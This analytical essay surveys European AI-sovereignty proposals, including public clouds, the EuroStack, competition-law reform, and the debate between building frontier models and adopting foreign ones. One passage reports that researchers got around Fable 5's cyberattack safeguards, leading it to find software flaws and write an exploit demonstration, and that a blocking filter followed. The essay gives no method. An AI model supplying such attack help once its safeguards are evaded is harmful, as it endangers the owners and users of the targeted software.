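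The AI Now Institute editors say that public authorities have to choose the cheapest supplier. This overstates the problem, because van Sparrentak and de Heer report that Amsterdam already considers sustainability and privacy when it buys technology. Their reform would require public authorities to do what cities can already partly do by choice.

The proposal needs less new money than the others because it draws on money governments already spend, though they would certainly have to pay for switching and might pay higher prices. Bonfiglio says Microsoft's hold on office software is total because email, files and video calls come in one package. He thinks someone could build a rival from existing European and open-source products, such as Nextcloud and LibreOffice, as long as customers didn't have to put it together themselves.

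Trade policy is another obstacle. Burcu Kilic argues that what companies call trade barriers are often tools of industrial policy. Companies could easily call a preference for European suppliers a trade barrier. Draghi wanted low barriers with the United States to secure access to American models and chips, so governments may have to choose between that access and a protected market for European software. They could reduce the conflict by specifying what they need, such as the ability to change supplier, and letting any company that meets the requirement compete.

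### Public clouds and public models

Rikap wants the EU to own part of the industry. She proposes a public cloud, foundation models governed as a commons, and a strategy to bring researchers back from Big Tech. A new European institution, independent of companies and national governments, would oversee the cloud and the models and weigh AI projects against their use of energy and water. Developers could sell through the public cloud as well as train on it, so start-ups that use public supercomputers would no longer need to move to American clouds to sell their products.

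She doesn't say what her plan would cost or where the customers would come from, although her own essay shows why they would be hard to find. She describes the hyperscalers' clouds as supermarkets of ready-made services. She also counts eighty strategic partners of Google in Europe and doubts they would break their agreements for an EU grant. They would have just as little reason to leave for a public cloud with fewer services. Public purchasing could supply the first users, so her plan depends on something like van Sparrentak and de Heer's reform.

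*European Public AI Policy Brief* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) gives a more practical version. It proposes that the EU's planned gigafactories store open datasets and models permanently and run finished models for users. The centres would serve companies, universities and public bodies instead of relying on one large customer. Europe would also develop a family of permanently open models at or near the frontier. Unlike Rikap, who says economic gains should be secondary, the brief leaves room for commercial work.

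Zuzanna Warso, whose organisation Open Future published that brief, offers a way to judge such projects. She calls digital infrastructure public if it meets three tests:

- **Attributes:** anyone can use it, because it is open and works with other systems.
- **Functions:** it serves social and economic purposes that support people and institutions.
- **Ownership:** governments or citizens take part in producing, funding and controlling it.

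A private company's open-weight model could pass the first test but fail the third. A public supercomputer passes the third, but if a start-up uses it to train a closed model, the public has no right to the result. Warso would change how the EU pays for infrastructure, because its research programmes mostly fund short projects and seldom the maintenance that follows. The cost depends on whether "infrastructure" means only software or also data centres, which she leaves open.

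Public ownership does not remove the dependence on Nvidia. A ministry that builds a cloud will probably buy the same chips as a start-up, and the editors concede that Europe can do little more than encourage competition among foreign chip makers by placing modest orders. The best reply is that owning foreign chips is still safer than renting them from a foreign cloud. A public owner can also keep older chips running for research when a company in debt would have to replace them.

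### The EuroStack and a federation of clouds

Francesca Bria's EuroStack, the most ambitious proposal, would cover cloud computing, advanced chips, AI, digital identity, data sharing and payments. Bria would start with digital IDs, a digital euro and systems for exchanging data, since welfare and healthcare increasingly rely on such services. A task force of national innovation agencies, growing companies and industry leaders would bring existing projects together under independent governance.

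A European Technological Sovereignty Fund, financed partly by taxes on Big Tech, would pay for it with grants and equity and would try to attract private capital. Bria also wants the money to come with rules that guarantee fair access to digital services and stop a company from controlling both cloud infrastructure and AI applications.

Bria's essay has no budget for the EuroStack. She cites Draghi's €800 billion, which was not meant for digital infrastructure alone, and supports a €100 billion European AI initiative modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Without a price for each layer, nobody can tell whether the fund could pay for advanced chips, which she calls a challenging goal, or only for digital identity and payments. A defender could reply that her order of work limits the risk, because identity and payment systems would be useful even if Europe never made an advanced chip.

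If Bonfiglio could restart Gaia-X, he would split it into a think tank that sets standards and a company that sells services. Members' fees would fund the company at first, and private and public investors could join later. He argues that most businesses don't need a hyperscaler's almost unlimited capacity. His argument is plausible for storing files or running payroll, but weaker for training large AI models.

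Bonfiglio, who has a commercial interest in federations, also asks for political support and more freedom from competition and state-aid law. He complains that the law opens whatever taxpayers fund to everyone, including American companies. But von Thun describes a cloud programme, approved in December 2023, in which seven countries could give €1.2 billion to nineteen companies, all European, so competition law evidently does not rule out every such scheme.

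### A new ground for challenging partnerships

Cristina Caffarra would use competition authorities instead of subsidies. She argues that Big Tech companies now avoid merger rules by taking small stakes in start-ups, trading computing power for early access to products, or hiring a start-up's staff without buying the company.

To challenge a deal under British law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must first find that a merger has taken place, which requires that the companies have ceased to be distinct and are large enough to count. Only then does it ask whether the deal harms competition. In May 2024 the CMA said it did not believe Microsoft and Mistral had ceased to be distinct, so it did not go on to ask whether their partnership, which came with a €15 million investment, harmed competition.

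Caffarra's new argument concerns the second hurdle. Authorities usually define a market and estimate each company's share of it, but this reveals little when the market barely exists. She wants them to ask instead whether a company is combining its chips, computing power, data and money to occupy a new field before rivals can. She calls this strategy the "weaponization of scaled complements".

That would not have changed the Mistral decision, because the CMA never assessed harm. To review such a deal, Britain would need a broader definition of a merger or another power over partnerships. Her argument better fits Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the American start-up Inflection. Microsoft paid $650 million to hire key staff, including two co-founders. The CMA accepted that this could amount to a merger but cleared it because it found no material loss of competition in chatbots or foundation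 models.

Economists may object that companies often make better products by combining assets, so Caffarra's test could condemn almost anything a large company does. Mistral used its partnership with Microsoft to reach customers and has since built its own data centres, so Microsoft does not seem to have stopped it from competing. Caffarra replies that Big Tech deserves different treatment because of its record. It would be easier to defend a narrower test that let an authority act where a deal gives the larger company exclusive rights or lets it deny rivals the computing power they need.

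### Where the contributors conflict

These proposals conflict in places. Bria wants Europe to build at nearly every layer, with help from its most talented companies. Rikap rejects European champions along with American ones. The two could agree on publicly owned infrastructure, but Bria's fund would also buy shares in companies that Rikap expects to serve the hyperscalers. Bonfiglio wants competition law loosened for European providers, while Caffarra wants it applied more boldly. Bonfiglio also wants politicians to leave the design to industry, whereas Rikap wants democratic planning of what AI Europe produces and why.

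Fieke Jansen and Michelle Thorne question whether Europe should expand its computing at all. Data centres used about 4% of the EU's electricity in 2022, and they cite a forecast that consumption will rise by a third by 2026. They add that operators reserve far more grid capacity than they use, which keeps others from connecting. These problems remain when the owner is European. Bria acknowledges the problem and wants decarbonised, efficient data centres, but Jansen and Thorne see a question of justice that engineering cannot settle. The best reply on Bria's behalf is that moving existing work from an American cloud to a European one need not raise total demand much, but this does not apply to new centres for training ever larger models.

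Sarah Chander and Seda Gürses object to what the computers are used for. They report that Frontex, the EU's border agency, planned to spend €260 million on IT systems and €180 million on border surveillance equipment in 2023. They also argue that cloud services reorganise the institutions that adopt them, so that a transport authority or a car maker comes to depend on its provider for daily operations. Institutions could become just as dependent on a European provider. Bria's digital IDs need particular care, since Warso reports criticism that Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, excluded vulnerable people from public services. The democratic control Bria proposes could limit such abuses, but the EU's border systems are already under public control.

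## Reception, the case for champions, and EU policy since 2024

### Who took up the collection

Most of the visible attention to AI Now's collection came from people who had worked on it. Warso and the Green Web Foundation announced it by presenting their own chapters, and Kim van Sparrentak, the member of the European Parliament with the clearest link to it, had co-written another chapter. Someone posted the AI Now Institute's summary to Nexa, a mailing list at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. The post made the summary available to academic readers but doesn't show what they thought of it.

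The argument reached the French business press in 2026, when the journalist Guillaume Renouard asked in Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* whether Europe's AI strategy is deepening the dependence on American technology that it is supposed to reduce. This was also the collection's central concern, but Renouard was writing about the series of articles that Kaltheuner and Saari wrote that year.

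There is no well-known direct rebuttal of the collection, and no well-known official EU document cites it, although either could exist unnoticed in a consultation file. The people with the main opposing views were advising European governments rather than responding to AI Now.

### Bigger budgets and a sovereignty package

The EU announced a target of €200 billion for AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Open Future's *From frameworks to factories*. *Back to the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives €50 billion for the same scheme. The €200 billion includes private money. In April the Commission followed with its AI Continent Action Plan, which promised gigafactories alongside the smaller AI factories.

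On 3 June 2026 the commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented the Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains a second Chips Act and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, and Open Future counts a further €100 billion of investment announced with it. That month the Commission also chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build EUROPA, an open model that will cover all 24 official EU languages and have over 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). These details come from *造，还是投降？* ("Build, or surrender?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

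Some of this resembles what AI Now's contributors wanted. Tiwari had asked for open licences on publicly funded work, and EUROPA is meant to be open. Several contributors had warned that help with training models achieves little while American companies control the clouds where those models run, and the new act at least covers cloud and AI in one law. Three months after the package came out, however, Journal du Net reported Kaltheuner and Saari's complaint that the EU still treats cloud and AI as separate markets.

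Other EU steps go against the advice. AI Now wanted governments to examine whether AI investment brings the promised benefits before committing more money, but the EU announced the sums first. The money is also hard to trace. Open Future, Warso's organisation, asks whether anyone can verify the EU's investment claims, and warns that without a clearer picture nobody can hold decision-makers to account. This also weakens conditions on public money, because a government cannot enforce them if it cannot trace the payments.

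AI Now's researchers tried to influence these decisions. Within days of the April 2025 plan's release, Saari and Kaltheuner published a breakdown of it in the newsletter *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*. But Draghi, the EuroStack campaign and European cloud companies were pressing for some of the same things, so any resemblance to the collection does not show that the collection influenced the package.

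### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June, nine days after Virkkunen's presentation, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order became the best-known example in the sovereignty debate. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality when people logged in, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

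According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time.

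Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose them. Although Washington did not single out Europe, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

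Supporters of champions can therefore say that a foreign government has switched off a leading model once and may do so again. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, writes that the episode made Mistral more appealing than ever, but also that the company is still trying to catch up with the leading models and relies on American technology to do so, which critics of champions can cite. Kaltheuner and Saari responded within three days that Europe's problem runs "far deeper" than access to frontier models. A similar order could affect a European model that runs on Amazon's cloud. Mistral's own data centres would keep working, but they will eventually need new American chips.

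The episode also counts against some of the advice in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union’s Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026). In May, the paper advised Europe to strengthen its place inside the Western system of technology controls and not to exclude cloud providers by nationality. A month later, those controls cut off allies and rivals alike. The advice on cloud providers may still be right, but belonging to the Western camp did not protect European users.

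The practical damage was smaller than some accounts suggest, including Huxiu's report that European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly lost their best tools. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available. The easiest replacement for a European customer was an older model from the same American company. An order covering every model, a year after customers had built their work around them, would be far more serious.

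### The case for using AI instead of building it

Three months later, in her September 2026 State of the Union address, Commission President von der Leyen argued that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier models of its own. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, also called for a focus on productivity. Politico then reported that the EU was shifting its emphasis from building the best models to spreading existing ones through the economy.

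*Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, had already made the economic case for this. It came out five days after the AI Now collection and starts with cost. Nvidia's AI chips cost more than $30,000 each, and Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly held 600,000 of them. Those chips would have cost $18 billion, more than twice the €7 billion budget of the EU's supercomputing network for 2021–2027. If past trends continued, training a single leading model would cost $60 billion by 2030.

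Bruegel doubts that more computers would be enough. A start-up also needs investors, a cloud with a full range of services, and a way to sell its product. Microsoft can add a new model to its office software, while a start-up that trained one on a public supercomputer has no such outlet.

This diagnosis is nearly the same as Rikap's, but she wants a public cloud, while Bruegel wants regulators to allow partnerships and mergers with Big Tech unless the contracts shut out competitors. European companies would then adapt existing models or build applications on them, which takes far less computing power.

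Recent cases support Bruegel on growth. Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, runs entirely on models it buys from others, and in autumn 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion. Its chief executive, Max Junestrand, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. But he also said that of course it hurts Europe to receive new models later than the United States.

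The AI Now Institute objects that success of this kind also enlarges the American companies' market, as Lovable's growing use of Google Cloud shows. In its summary, Kaltheuner and Saari argue that more supply and more demand will not be enough to disentangle Europe from the dominant American companies. The objection is serious if the aim is to keep profits in Europe or secure supply. It matters less to a government that mainly wants higher productivity, because a factory that saves money with an American model is still better off.

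The autumn shift fits AI Now's doubts about a race between countries. But it goes against AI Now's warning against promoting AI uncritically in areas such as welfare, because a general campaign for adoption could do that. So far, mostly the emphasis has changed. The shift doesn't contradict the EUROPA project, since an open model in 24 languages can be useful without being the best in the world.

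### Mensch's case for building

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered the adoption camp on 15 October 2026 in a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender". He called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) and *Mistral-Chef* (KIberblick, 2026), a German summary and critique, set out his reasoning.

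Mensch begins with the internet, where Europeans built applications on other people's platforms. European companies now pay more than €260 billion a year to American cloud and software providers. He expects dependence on AI to be worse because the internet at least runs on open protocols that nobody owns, while the owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid some uses or withdraw a version. He also argues that, for security, a state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it relies on and be sure of keeping access to them.

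DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, agrees with him on the economics. Kutylowski told Politico that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of on engineers' salaries. When the model is American, the fee leaves Germany, where most of a salary paid in Cologne would have stayed.

The argument about ownership is sound, but it also applies to Mistral. KIberblick points out that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is still someone else's model, though under a more convenient legal system. This is close to AI Now's position, since Rikap objects to dominant companies of any nationality. Mensch has an obvious interest in the argument, because Mistral plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. His opponents have an interest too, since companies like Legora depend on models they buy. The €260 billion covers all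 kinds of cloud and software, so it does not measure how much a European AI model would save.

The strongest argument for Mistral may be that even a model somewhat behind the best could help Europeans refuse bad terms and keep prices down. Huxiu compares Mistral to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Critics asked why Europe should pay to duplicate the free American GPS, and Galileo came late, ran over budget and had an outage of several days in 2019. But the US military had deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and with Galileo, Europeans no longer have to accept whatever Washington decides about satellite navigation.

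That would justify paying to keep a second-best supplier in business, which is a more modest goal than building a world-leading champion. But the analogy is limited because Galileo is public infrastructure, whereas a foreign company could buy Mistral. A navigation system also stays useful for many years, while a model can fall behind within months unless someone keeps paying to train its successor.

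### Sovereignty as leverage

The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects the idea that Europe must own its technology. In the foreword, Blair and two other former prime ministers, Sanna Marin and Matteo Renzi, argue that sovereignty is about "leverage and choice". On this view, building a European version of everything would be unaffordable, and Europe's large market and advanced manufacturing already give it bargaining power.

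ECFR gives the example of lithography, the technique that ASML's machines use to print chips. Europe leads the world in it, and Washington wants to keep those machines out of China, so the EU could offer to go on restricting their export in return for a guaranteed supply of AI chips.

The institute is less opposed to public investment than its slogan suggests. It estimates that the United States has 17 times as much computing capacity as Europe, and it wants Europe to secure at least 10% of the world total.

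Cristina Caffarra, who contributed to the AI Now collection, attacks this kind of reasoning in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She objects mainly to the idea that Europe should offer almost anything for access to frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for hyperscalers, and less to the wish for the models themselves. Her objection is strongest where Europe gives something permanent, such as a grid connection, for access that Washington can withdraw overnight.

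Kaltheuner and Saari are more cautious. They write that whether and how much Europe should build is a political question they do not try to answer in their series, and they ask only that governments be clear about the trade-offs. That is honest, but it gives little help to a minister who has to choose between Mensch's position and Blair's.

European leverage also remains unproven. The June order ended when Anthropic and the US government reached an agreement, and there is no sign that European pressure played a part. EU countries would have to overcome their disagreements to sustain a threat over lithography, and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

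### Chinese models on European servers

Ecosia, a German search engine, found another way to avoid American models. In autumn 2026 it dropped Mistral for the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which it runs on European servers, and halved its costs. The table compares this arrangement with the four aims that people call sovereignty.

| Aim | What Ecosia's approach achieves | What dependence remains |
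|---|---|---|
| Legal control over data | The Chinese developer never receives users' data | The server's owner must also be outside foreign jurisdiction |
| Continuity of supply | Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy | New versions come from China, and new chips mostly from Nvidia |
| Freedom to switch | Customers can move the same model to another host | Few European hosts can run the largest models |
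| Profit in Europe | Hosting fees stay in Europe | European model developers earn nothing |

The arrangement would have kept working through an order like the one in June, but the next version is its weak point. Mensch says that "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence", because the developer decides what to release, when, and under which licence. KIberblick notes that Kimi K3 already comes with licence conditions, which its developer can change for the next release. Huxiu suggests that the EU might also restrict Chinese models in critical industries. A company that had built its systems around one would then have to replace it.

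European developers keep the same discretion. Mistral announced Large 4 as an open-weight model on 6 October 2026, but promised the weights only for the end of the month and named no licence. When KIberblick checked on 26 October, neither had appeared, and customers had to wait for Mistral to decide on both.

A government could treat open models as a reserve. Lawfare has published a proposal for "AI latency", meaning the ability to produce a good enough replacement quickly if Europe loses access to the best systems. Europe would use or train open-weight models, share computing and data, keep skilled people, and decide in advance what kind of disruption would trigger the plan. This costs less than a permanent race with American laboratories, but keeping skilled people is difficult. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, wrote in reply to Mensch's essay that frontier laboratories are where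 young researchers learn the underlying principles and where new start-ups come from. If he is right, Europe has to build good models regularly to keep the ability to build them.

### Whether AI is worth the money

In 2024 the AI Now Institute reasonably asked whether robust evidence supported the claims about AI's economic benefits.

The doubt about what AI can do now looks much less credible. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Customers are also paying for AI, as Kutylowski's remark about engineering budgets and the valuations of Legora and Lovable show. A government that still based its plans on AI being mostly hype would be making a serious mistake.

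Productivity across the whole economy is a separate matter, because it depends on how many companies use AI and how much they gain. Eurostat figures cited in Huxiu show that only 20% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The rate was 55% among large companies and about 19% among small and medium-sized ones, and it ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. If companies using AI produced half of Europe's output and AI made each of them 4% more productive, total output would rise by only 2%. Valuations and adoption rates don't measure the actual gain, so this part of AI Now's question remains open.

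The low adoption rates support von der Leyen and Bruegel over Mensch on where to spend additional money, at least if the aim is growth. But the more useful AI becomes, the more harm losing access would do, which strengthens Mensch's case for a reserve and makes AI Now's warning about concentrated power more important. Subsidising a model developer also does little for the four in five smaller companies that don't yet use AI, unless price or language is holding them back. EUROPA could help with language, and Romania would be a good place to test whether it does.
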